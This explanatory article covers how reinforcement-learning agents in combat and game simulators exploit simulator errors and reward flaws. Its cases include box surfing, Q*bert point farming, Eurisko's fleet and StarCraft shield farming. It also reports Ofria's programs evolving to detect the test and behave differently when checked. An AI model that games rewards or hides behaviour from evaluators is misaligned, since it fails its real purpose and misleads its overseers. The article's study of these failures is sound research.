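# How Gaps Between Combat Simulators and Reality Teach Military AI Exploitable Behaviour

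## Why a learning system finds the errors in its simulator

Combat AI is software that steers, aims or chooses tactics for a weapon system such as a drone or a fighter aircraft. Developers train most of it in simulators, which are programs that compute how an aircraft would fly, what its sensors would show, and what its weapons and opponents would do. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) gives the standard reasons. A learning system needs a great deal of experience, and experience with real aircraft is scarce, expensive and often classified. It is also dangerous, since a system that learns by trial and error will lose many fights before it wins any. Simulators also generate experience quickly. *Physical AI* (2026) cites a robotics project that generated 780,000 simulated movements in 11 hours, equal to about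 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more of a numerical reward. This produces a policy, a rule that turns the system's observations into actions. In work by Dantas and colleagues at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, two simulated F-16 fighters faced two others beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and missiles. About every five seconds, the policy received the angles, distances and speed differences between the aircraft and returned a heading and an airspeed. The reward rose when the policy's side pointed at its opponents while they pointed elsewhere, and rose further if that side also had a speed advantage.

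A policy like this chooses nearly at random at first. After each batch of simulated flying, the algorithm shifts the policy towards the choices that led to more reward. The most successful of the four algorithms that Dantas and colleagues compared went through 500,000 steps in under seven hours on average. At five seconds a step, that is roughly 700 hours of simulated combat.

Nothing in this loop compares the simulated fight with a real one. The algorithm learns only from the reward, so it reinforces manoeuvres that succeed because of errors in the simulated physics as well as those that succeed because the physics is accurate.

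### Three failures that look alike

A fidelity gap is any difference between a simulator and the real situation it represents, whether in physics, sensors, weapons, opponents, rules or timing. Every simulator has these gaps because it simplifies. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) warns that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases. A policy can also perform poorly outside its simulator for other reasons, which need different remedies.

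Suppose a fighter policy earns reward for every second its aircraft's nose points at the opponent. If it learns to trail the opponent forever and never end the fight, the problem is a reward flaw, because a learning system would game that badly chosen score even in a perfect simulator. If it learns turns so tight that they would tear the wings off a real aircraft, because nobody gave the simulated wings a breaking point, it has learned a simulator exploit. If it learns sound pursuit at high altitude but pursues less well near the ground, where it never trained, this is an ordinary loss of performance in new conditions.

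Flaws in the reward and in the simulator both lead to specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective while failing its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, include the exploitation of simulator bugs and attribute it to "a failure of abstraction", in which the designer assumed something about the world that the program does not enforce. A simulator exploit differs from other specification gaming in that its score depends on a fidelity gap, so the same behaviour would not earn that score in reality.

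This suggests a test. Correct the simulator, leave the reward alone, and run the same behaviour again. Would it still pay?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which researchers rewarded a learning system with the game's own points. The boat circled a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. The flaw was the choice of points as the reward, not an error in the game, so the same behaviour would score just as well in a flawless copy.

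The other case is military. In 1997 a researcher, Feldt, used digital evolution, a search method that repeatedly copies and varies its best-scoring candidates, to design brake control for aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that candidates scored close to perfectly almost at once, even with heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the number representing the force was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. With the arithmetic corrected, the same braking would earn a terrible score.

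Behaviour that suffers only an ordinary loss of performance passes the test, as the boat's circling does. Unlike the circling, sound pursuit at high altitude also serves its purpose there, so a second check is needed on whether the rewarded behaviour is what the designer wanted. If it is, there is no loophole to close, and the remedy is more varied training or a narrower permitted use.

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the reward or the environment needs repair, but call the line between the two fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task. The line between an exploit and an ordinary loss of performance can also blur. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that few simulators model how a battery's voltage sags under heavy load, so a robot's policy may rely on motor power that the real machine lacks. This fidelity gap causes the shortfall, yet accelerating hard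 probably still helps on the real machine, though less than in simulation. It seems best to reserve the word "exploit" for behaviour that loses its advantage over alternatives that don't rely on the simulator's error once that error is corrected.

### Where simulators depart from reality

Researchers often sort these gaps by their place in the training loop. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), for example, distinguishes gaps in observations, actions, transitions (how the world responds) and reward. For combat, sorting them by what the simulator gets wrong is more useful.

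- Flight and contact physics: airflow, friction and bending structures are hard to compute, so simulators simplify them; the F-16s of Dantas and colleagues never changed altitude.
- Sensors: many simulators supply perfect state information, meaning exact, noise-free knowledge of both sides' positions and motion, which no real sensor gives; the AI pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 had it.
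- Weapon effects: some rule must turn a shot into a hit, a miss or a degree of damage, and that rule may be much more generous than a real gun or missile.
- Opponents: scripted opponents do not adapt, and a policy can fit itself to their habits.
- Safety rules: minimum distances and altitude floors bind real pilots, while a simulator enforces only the rules that somebody programmed.
- Timing and rounding: a computer advances the world in small jumps and stores numbers with limited precision, so errors can build up or, as with the carrier brakes, a number can overflow.

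Sensor gaps are easy to underrate because a simulator provides perfect information by default. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists what prevents a real machine from having it: calibration errors, changing light, blocked views and the limits of estimating an object's position from camera images.

Engineers can narrow some gaps by system identification, or fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements of the real machine. They can also use a learned simulator, which is a neural network trained on recorded data. Armed forces also have a formal procedure called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification means checking that a simulator is built as specified, validation means checking that it matches reality well enough, and accreditation means officially accepting it for a stated use.

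How closely a simulator must match reality depends on the task, because an error matters to the extent that reward depends on what the simulator gets wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives the correct value for every policy, because no reward depends on the static.

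### How far a small error can carry

J_sim(π) is the average total reward that a policy π collects in the simulator, and J_real(π) is the average it would collect in reality. Training searches for the policy with the highest J_sim, while the user wants a high J_real. Transfer is how well a policy trained in one setting performs in another, and "zero-shot" transfer is transfer without further training. If J_sim and J_real were always equal, a policy that maximised J_sim would also maximise J_real without further training.

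Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let each step's reward count for slightly less than that of the step before, by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99 the largest possible total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Finally, let ε be the most by which the simulator can misjudge the probability of any outcome of a single step, in any situation and for any action. (The technical name for this measure is total variation distance.) A result known as the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002, then states:

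|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

The bound follows from running the same policy in both worlds side by side. At each step the two histories diverge with probability at most ε, so the probability that they have diverged after t steps is at most tε. Once they diverge, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected discounted difference is at most ε(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), which is the right-hand side above. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 9.9 out of a possible 100. An error of one in a thousand per step can therefore shift the total reward by about a tenth of its maximum, because an early divergence affects everything that follows.

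Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improved on this by noticing that tε overcounts, because histories that have already diverged cannot diverge again. Their exact limit for the same numbers is about 9.0, and they construct a pair of worlds that reaches it. A combat example is a simulator in which a fighter that gets behind its opponent stays there for ever, collecting 1 point per step, while in reality the opponent has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of escaping for good. The policy earns 100 in the simulator and about 91 in reality. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent, the real total is about 50.

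The simulator may overrate the policy that training selects and underrate the one that performs best in reality. The selected policy can therefore fall short of the best one by up to twice the limit on the error in any single policy's score. An error that raised every policy's score equally would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) accordingly defines exploitation by how policies rank, and covers exploitation and the gaming of flawed rewards in a single theory.

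All of this assumes that ε holds everywhere, but testers usually measure an average over recorded data, which guarantees much less. A simulator that is exact in 99.9 per cent of the recorded situations and completely wrong in the other 0.1 per cent has an average error of 0.001, the same figure as before. A policy, though, does not visit situations in the same proportions as the recording. If training arrives at a policy that brings about one of the faulty situations and stays there, the error is 1 at every step, and a total of 100 in the simulator can correspond to a total of 1 in reality. Dann and colleagues make the same point about a model that is 99 per cent accurate on average but fails on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

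A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) allows an average, but over the situations that the policy brings about in the simulator, and nobody knows which those are until training is over. The problem is worse for learned simulators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error: imperfect learning within the range of the training data, and policies that move to states the data never covered, where the network can only extrapolate. Recordings of competent pilots contain few of the strange manoeuvres that a half-trained policy produces.

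Dann and colleagues propose to train the simulator against an adversary, a policy trained to make the simulated and real totals differ as much as possible. They prove that finding such a policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is, in essence, the simulator's one-step error. In their experiments, the method cut prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The proof also helps to explain why exploits are so common. Reinforcement learning is good at finding simulator errors, so normal training will find them unintentionally wherever they increase the reward.

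Still, the lemma gives only an upper bound, which a given policy may not reach. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a test on a simulated two-link pendulum in which a learned model's predicted returns stayed close to the actual ones. It attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because over a ten-step plan without discounting, an ε of 0.001 can shift the total return by at most 0.045 out of 10. A policy trained on the outcome of whole engagements has much less of this protection.

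### What selection does to an error

Training selects policies by their scores in the simulator, so it favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose that 10,000 policies differ in real quality, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator scores each policy as its real quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so it is as likely to underrate a policy as to overrate it.

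The simulated score is the sum of a policy's real quality and the simulator's error, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 5.4. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the winner's real quality is about 2.7. That is far better than a policy picked at random, but the policy with the highest real quality among the 10,000 would have had about 3.85.

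Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias and show that it is never negative on average. Choosing the policy that looks best on a sample of simulated worlds overstates what it will achieve, even when the errors are unbiased. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues had already hypothesised in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly.

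Suppose everything stays the same, except that one of the 10,000 policies happens to trigger a programming error that adds 20 points to its score. That policy wins with a score of around 20, since its best rival scores about 5.4. Its expected real quality is 0, the same as that of a policy chosen at random. If the bug added 200 points, the winning score would be around 200 and the expected quality would still be 0.

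More search makes this worse. Suppose one policy in 10,000 triggers the bug. A search through 100 policies will miss it 99 times out of 100, and its winner will have a real quality of about 1.8. A search through 100,000 policies will find about ten that trigger it, and the winner will be the best-scoring of those ten, with a real quality of about 1.1. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms, saying that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed.

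The two versions of the example differ in the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for reward errors in language model training, and its argument about selection by score is general. If errors are independent of quality and have light tails, as normal errors do, demanding ever higher scores raises expected quality without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling. If the tails are sufficiently heavy, the expected quality of what is selected falls back to the overall average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that for errors with a power-law tail, which is particularly heavy, the score can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

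The example simplifies real training in two ways. First, reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps rather than drawing thousands of unrelated ones, so it reaches a bug only if rewarding steps or a lucky accident lead there. After that, each further adjustment tends to make the policy trigger the bug more often. Second, the independence assumption is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues concede for their own setting. In air combat the dependence could easily be negative. If only reckless flying triggers a bug, the winning policy will be worse than one chosen at random.

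One common defence is domain randomization, which varies a simulator's parameters during training so that the policy cannot depend on one setting. Muratore and colleagues show that the bias shrinks, on average, as the number of sampled settings grows, and policies they trained this way ran on two real balancing machines without further training. In the example above, averaging each policy's score over 25 simulators with independent errors would cut the standard deviation of the error to 0.2. The best of 10,000 policies would then score about 3.9 and have a real quality of about 3.8. But randomization reduces only errors that differ between settings. Varying the weight of the aircraft or the stiffness of the cable would not have fixed the arithmetic in the carrier-landing program. A bug that adds 20 points to a policy's score in all 25 simulators also adds 20 points to its average score.

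## Game-playing agents that exploited bugs in the engine

Games are useful for studying simulator exploits because researchers can replay every move and often identify the rule in the program that rewarded a behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from two collections of researchers' anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the source of the carrier-landing story, contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues followed it with 26 more from across machine learning, including 16 new first-hand accounts.

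### Hide-and-seek

In the best documented case, the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players against each other (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a space with randomly placed walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The physics engine MuJoCo calculates how everything moves and collides. Each player is a sphere that can push itself around, grab the nearest object, or lock an object so that only its own team can unlock it.

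A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns points. At each step after that, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite score. Nobody earns points for touching a box or a ramp. But both teams learn at the same time, so each improvement by one team gives the other a new problem to solve.

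At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into forts and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to drag ramps up to the forts and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games in total, seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it across the floor to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the chasing and the forts but not this behaviour.

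Box surfing works because a player's "move" action applies a force to the player's own body, and the program does not check whether that body is on the ground. Grabbing an object binds it to the player, so a seeker that stands on a box, grabs it and moves forward takes the box along. A real person moves by pushing backwards against something, and a person standing on a crate can only push against the crate. The forces on the person and the crate are equal and opposite, so they cancel within the pair, and the crate does not glide across the room. The game breaks Newton's third law because it applies a force to the player without an opposite force on anything else.

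Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but according to Baker and colleagues' explanation, the fault was in the players' means of movement, which the researchers had designed themselves. MuJoCo correctly calculated the effects of a force that should not have existed, so checking only the engine would not have revealed the fault.

An earlier exploit broke no law of physics, but it did break an unwritten rule that the playground has an edge. The first versions had none, and Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They say the hiders always won this way, whereas Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, says this happened only "in rare cases". The researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for straying too far outside an 18-metre square.

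The trick also limited what the agents learned, because an exploit that wins easily removes the pressure to learn anything else. In comparison runs without walls and with one player on each side, hiders again ran away behind boxes, and only two of the six stages of strategy appeared.

Two more exploits came from the way the engine handles contact. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the game. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. The contact calculation presumably created the energy for this launch.

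Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the game, and the hiders adapted by locking every box before building their shelter. But their reward kept falling, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. They were preparing for an attack that no real opponent could make, and much of the locking would be unnecessary if the movement rule were corrected. One side's use of a simulator exploit can therefore spoil the other side's training too, which matters for any combat policy that learns by fighting copies of itself.

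Box surfing was hard to detect from the training metrics. Baker and colleagues call reward an insufficient measure of what the teams have learned, because one team's gain is the other's loss. They also tracked how far objects moved, but box surfing caused only a slight increase in box movement, though it was obvious to people watching the games. It also emerged late, after about 91 billion steps of play. Anyone who had stopped training at 110 million games, when the ramp defence appeared, would have had no sign that the movement rule was faulty.

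### Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 slightly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each, ranks them by score alone, and averages the top 50, giving higher scorers more weight.

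In one of three training runs, the network completed the first level and then made its character hop around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the cubes blinked and the network gained close to a million points before the time limit. The game's counter stops at 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. The previous best score for a learning system was around 24,000.

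The network could not do this reliably. It scored near a million in 8 of 30 test games and far lower in the other 22, so hardly any game ended close to the average of 263,242. The standard deviation was 433,050, and a spread much larger than the average is a useful sign that a score has two quite different sources. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Nobody seems to have traced the faulty code, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the cause is unknown. They ran the game on an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, so the fault could have been in the emulator. But in a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened for Atari players, one player reported reproducing the bug on a real console, and another recalled running into it before without noticing the extra points. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, doubted that the arcade machine would behave the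 same way, according to BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*. The bug is probably specific to the home console version.

This makes Q\*bert an awkward example of a simulator exploit. The trick also works on the real Atari console, so there is no fidelity gap if the emulator represents the Atari cartridge. There is a gap if the game represents the arcade machine, where the trick would probably fail. Whether a behaviour counts as a simulator exploit therefore depends on what the program represents. That can be a matter of taste for a game, but a combat simulator represents the real aircraft and its weapons.

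### Energy from nowhere

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a simple example from 1994, when the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated animals built from blocks with powered joints and selected the fastest swimmers. Some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

The cause was the way the simulator advanced time. It used Euler's method, which takes the speed and acceleration at the start of each small step and treats them as constant until the next. A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let x be its distance from the centre, v its speed, h the length of a step in seconds, and ω its natural frequency in radians per second. Euler's method computes:

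x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

The weight's energy, per unit of mass, is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Putting the new values into this formula makes the cross terms cancel and leaves:

E_new = E(1 + ω²h²)

The energy of the weight on the spring should stay constant, but it grows at every step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second, which drag from the water could easily hide. If the weight swings ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second. A creature's limb is more complicated than a spring, but it follows the same pattern, in which slow movement looks right and very fast movement produces spurious energy. Selection for speed then favours twitching. Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method, which estimated its own error and adjusted the step length.

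Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a related problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps by the number of cells in the body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. With the longer steps, a robot's lowest cells could be above the ground at one step and inside it at the next, without the program registering a collision in between. The engine then corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards. A real foot has to use energy to press into the ground and gets back no more than it used, but these cells entered the ground without using energy and gained energy when the engine pushed them out. By repeating the cycle, the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

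Here the simulator's error depended on the design it was scoring. Its average error on large bodies would have been a poor guide to its error on the small ones that evolution produced. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the step was calculated.

### The boat that circled

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled for points instead of finishing the race. This resembles exploiting a bug, but the engine was working as designed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet still outscored human players.

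A real boat with the same scoring could also circle, but a real seeker could not surf a box. OpenAI therefore proposed remedies that change the goal the system learns, such as demonstrations by human players or feedback from people who watch it play.

Sims's project produced both kinds of failure. Before the swimmers, he had rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling is physically realistic, so the flaw was in the reward. He fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

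The fix does not always show which kind of fault caused the behaviour. Dharna and colleagues observe that the boat might never have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere, and moving them would have been a change to the game. To stop agents from running endlessly, Baker and colleagues changed both the playground and the reward. It is more reliable to ask whether the behaviour would still earn reward in an accurate simulator than to look at what the researchers fixed.

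### What a patch achieves

Fixing the arithmetic seems to have ended the carrier-landing problem, but a single fix is often not enough. After the hide-and-seek researchers fenced in the playground, the agents learned the ramp trick and box surfing. Sims's creatures had a second exploit, which used an error in the collision code to throw the creature into the air when two corners of the same body touched in a certain way. Agents trained to fight battles in StarCraft II also found a new loophole after their designers closed an earlier one.

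A similar problem arose in chemistry when William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' well-tested energy model. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search returned very low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

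Selection favours the highest-scoring policy, even when its score comes from a bug. Suppose one bug adds 200 points to a policy's score and another adds 20, while the best policy that exploits no bugs scores about 5. Fixing the larger bug leaves a policy that exploits the smaller one in first place. Each patch does make the simulator more accurate, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* counts this as a benefit, since evolution exposes faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden. But it takes many patches before the best remaining exploit scores below the best policy that exploits no bugs, and nobody can tell from the latest patch how many more are needed.

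Measuring the right quantity can work better than blocking a particular trick. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that outpaced their parents. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but the programs evolved to use their speed-up only part of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that would outpace its ancestors.

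These stories probably exaggerate how often exploits recur, because researchers submit anecdotes that are surprising and are less likely to report a simulator that needed only one fix. Repeated patching also sometimes works. After Sims patched his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Still, OpenAI says in its post on hide-and-seek that agents find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine "quite often".

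Later cases in Dharna and colleagues' collection show that an environment's clean record is weak evidence that it has no faults. One standard test in the dungeon game NetHack asks a player to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with extra rewards based on a language model's assessments of progress, and it passed the test 40 per cent of the time. It did this by staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared as other creatures at random, and when one next to the player appeared as the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so this was a reward flaw in the check for success. Earlier algorithms had not found it, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply. Better search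 would expose faults in an engine in the same way.

Greater skill can also make an agent less likely to exploit a bug. An OpenAI agent that played Minecraft, a building game, learned to make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The agent was rewarded for the item but could not use it, so it never got as far as making a wooden pickaxe. A second version, which had first learned from recordings of the opening minutes of human games, did not get stuck this way. The researchers attribute this to its existing ability to make real tools, which led to larger rewards later on. If that is right, an agent keeps using an exploit only while legitimate play earns less reward, and good demonstrations can sometimes prevent the exploit without a fix to the game.

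### Agents that never left the game

None of the hide-and-seek players, evolved swimmers or Q\*bert networks was meant to control anything outside its program. These cases are good evidence that training finds and exploits errors, but they don't show how the resulting policies perform elsewhere. Baker and colleagues ran five transfer tests on new tasks, such as building a shelter around a cylinder or counting boxes that had gone out of sight. Earlier training at hide-and-seek helped on three of the five. But the tests kept the same kinds of objects and the same actions, including the faulty movement rule, so they could not show how much worse a policy trained with that rule would perform without it.

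One experiment in the collection comes closer to the case of a combat simulator, because its simulator imitated another system that the researchers could also run. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In early trials, the player scored well by moving in a way that kept the monsters from shooting fireballs and made fireballs fade away when they did begin to form. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a policy of this kind fails in the actual game, usually because it steers the player toward situations far from the training data, where the imitation is wrong. They also pointed out that the player could read the imitation's internal memory, which a human player never sees, and that this gave it more information to use in steering the imitation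 into error. The fault was spread across the network's learned parameters, so it could not be corrected by changing a single line of code.

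## Simulated battles won through the rules of the simulation

Developers can check a physics engine against the movement of real objects. A battle simulation also needs rules for how much damage a hit does, how quickly a crew repairs it, and which side has won. People write these rules, often based on little more than judgement, and a program that searches for high scores can exploit them as it would a faulty collision routine.

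### Eurisko's armoured rocks

*Trillion Credit Squadron* is a fleet-combat game based on Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game. Players design fleets within a fixed budget, then fight each other using dice and tables. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered the national tournament with a fleet developed using his program Eurisko.

*Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a page for Traveller players, quotes the account in Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Eurisko designed fleets and compared them by having them fight each other. The other contestants in the tournament laughed at its strange-looking fleet, then lost to it in every round. Drexler quotes Lenat as saying that nobody connected with the program had played the game before the tournament, or even seen it played. They had the written rules, but no experience of what a fleet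 was supposed to look like.

collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, lists 96 ships, ten of them carried inside larger ones. Seventy-five belonged to a single class: a slow, heavily armoured missile ship of 11,100 tons, built into a small asteroid. Hobbyists in a forum discussion with Spinward Flow disagree about its purpose. One thinks these ships mainly soaked up enemy fire, while another thinks their many small missile batteries were also the fleet's main firepower.

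The best evidence about the rules is a draft from early 1982 by a tournament organiser, Housman (1982), in *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*. He does not mention Eurisko, but he says that "Rocks" won the first year's tournaments, not the wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" that many people had expected, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. He lists several faults that would have helped such a fleet or others like it:

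- Ammunition: missiles weighed nothing, so a one-ton turret could fire three per turn and reload for ever.
- Damage: a hit destroyed a whole battery if the ship had several of that type, but only weakened a lone battery by one step. Designers bought single batteries of many weapons just to absorb hits.
- Hitting: some combinations of modifiers made a ship statistically impossible to hit.
- Repair: crews repaired damage unrealistically fast.
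- Victory: some games counted every surviving ship, even if it could no longer fight or leave the system.

The missing missile weight mattered because battles were long, and some ran for more than 400 turns without a result. Housman proposed that a turret should hold 30 missiles, enough for ten turns, and that a ship should carry any others in magazines at 30 to the ton. Under that rule, a turret firing for 400 turns would need 1,200 missiles and 39 tons of magazines, whereas the old rules allowed the same firepower for one ton.

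Traveller's ships are imaginary, but the tournament rules misrepresented the game's own fictional world by treating missiles as weightless, since a newer edition gave each one a weight of 50 kilograms. A fleet that won because its missiles were weightless used a simulator exploit in this sense. Counting disabled ships towards victory was instead a reward flaw, because it would distort the result even if the rules modelled every weapon perfectly. Heavy armour may have been just a good design that other players had overlooked, rather than an exploit of either kind.

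The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but it is unclear how many of Housman's proposals they adopted. He planned to use them in consolation rounds until they became official. According to the forum discussion, Lenat replaced the slow armoured rocks with fast, unarmoured ships. Pete, a Traveller player who has researched both tournaments, says Eurisko's fleet won again. He knew of a published list only for the 1981 fleet, so it is hard to trace the second win to particular rules.

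Still, if the first fleet's design had reflected a general principle of space warfare, nearly the opposite design should not have been needed under the revised rules. However, the ships' permitted technology level also rose from 12 to 13, so closing the loopholes may not explain the whole change.

### Why StarCraft agents stopped killing their enemies

Eurisko's opponents could see its fleet on the table, but researchers using reinforcement learning may see only a rising reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents 14 small battles built in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side follows its own learned policy and observes only its surroundings, while the game's scripted AI controls the other side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

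An untrained team rarely wins, so the default reward also gives points for damage and kills. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, the team earns 1 point for each point of health or shield it removes from an enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The program then scales these points so that the total for a battle should lie between 0 and 20.

In *StarCraft II*, units of the Protoss race have energy shields that absorb damage before the units lose health. According to Blizzard's website for the game, shields recharge fairly quickly out of combat, but health does not. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his policies learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and then shoot the shields down again.

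An example shows why this earned points. Suppose five enemies each have 100 points of health and 50 of shield. A straightforward win earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory, a total of 1,000, which the program scales to 20.

Suppose four enemies are dead and the fifth has just lost its shield. Killing it earns 100 + 10 + 200 = 310 points. If the team instead backs away until the shield recovers and then destroys the shield again, it earns 50 points and returns to the same situation. Seven cycles earn 350 points, and the team can still collect the 310 afterwards if it has time.

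Training usually discounts later rewards, which limits how slow the cycle can be. Let a cycle take k steps, and use a discount factor of 0.99, as Samvelyan and colleagues did. Treat the kill as instantaneous. Postponing it by one cycle is worthwhile if:

0.99^k × (50 + 310) > 310

Postponing the kill is worth more than making it for cycles of up to 14 steps. The team faces the same choice after each cycle, so if postponing is better once, it is always better. With a ten-step cycle, cycling for ever is worth about 473 points, compared with 310 for the kill. The exploit works with longer cycles before the team has killed anyone. If all five enemies have lost their shields, each cycle can earn 250 points and the limit rises to 28 steps.

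Battles in the benchmark have a time limit, so the best exploit would be to keep cycling until just before the end and then win. But the observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list do not include a clock, and a policy that cannot track how long is left will sometimes run out of time before winning.

This would explain a result that *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports from battles between three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range. After brief training, the Stalkers won almost every battle. Then their average reward rose rapidly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The networks in these experiments had no memory by default, so they could not count the steps either.

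The exploit was also easy to reach from good play. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win this battle only by making the Zealots chase them around the map and killing them one after another. A team that already shoots and retreats can reach the exploit just by retreating for longer.

The flaw is in the reward, because recharging shields are part of StarCraft II and a more accurate copy of the game would reward the same cycle. Deducting points whenever an enemy's shield recovers would cancel the gain. Samvelyan and colleagues also provide a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which avoids the problem, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most of these battles.

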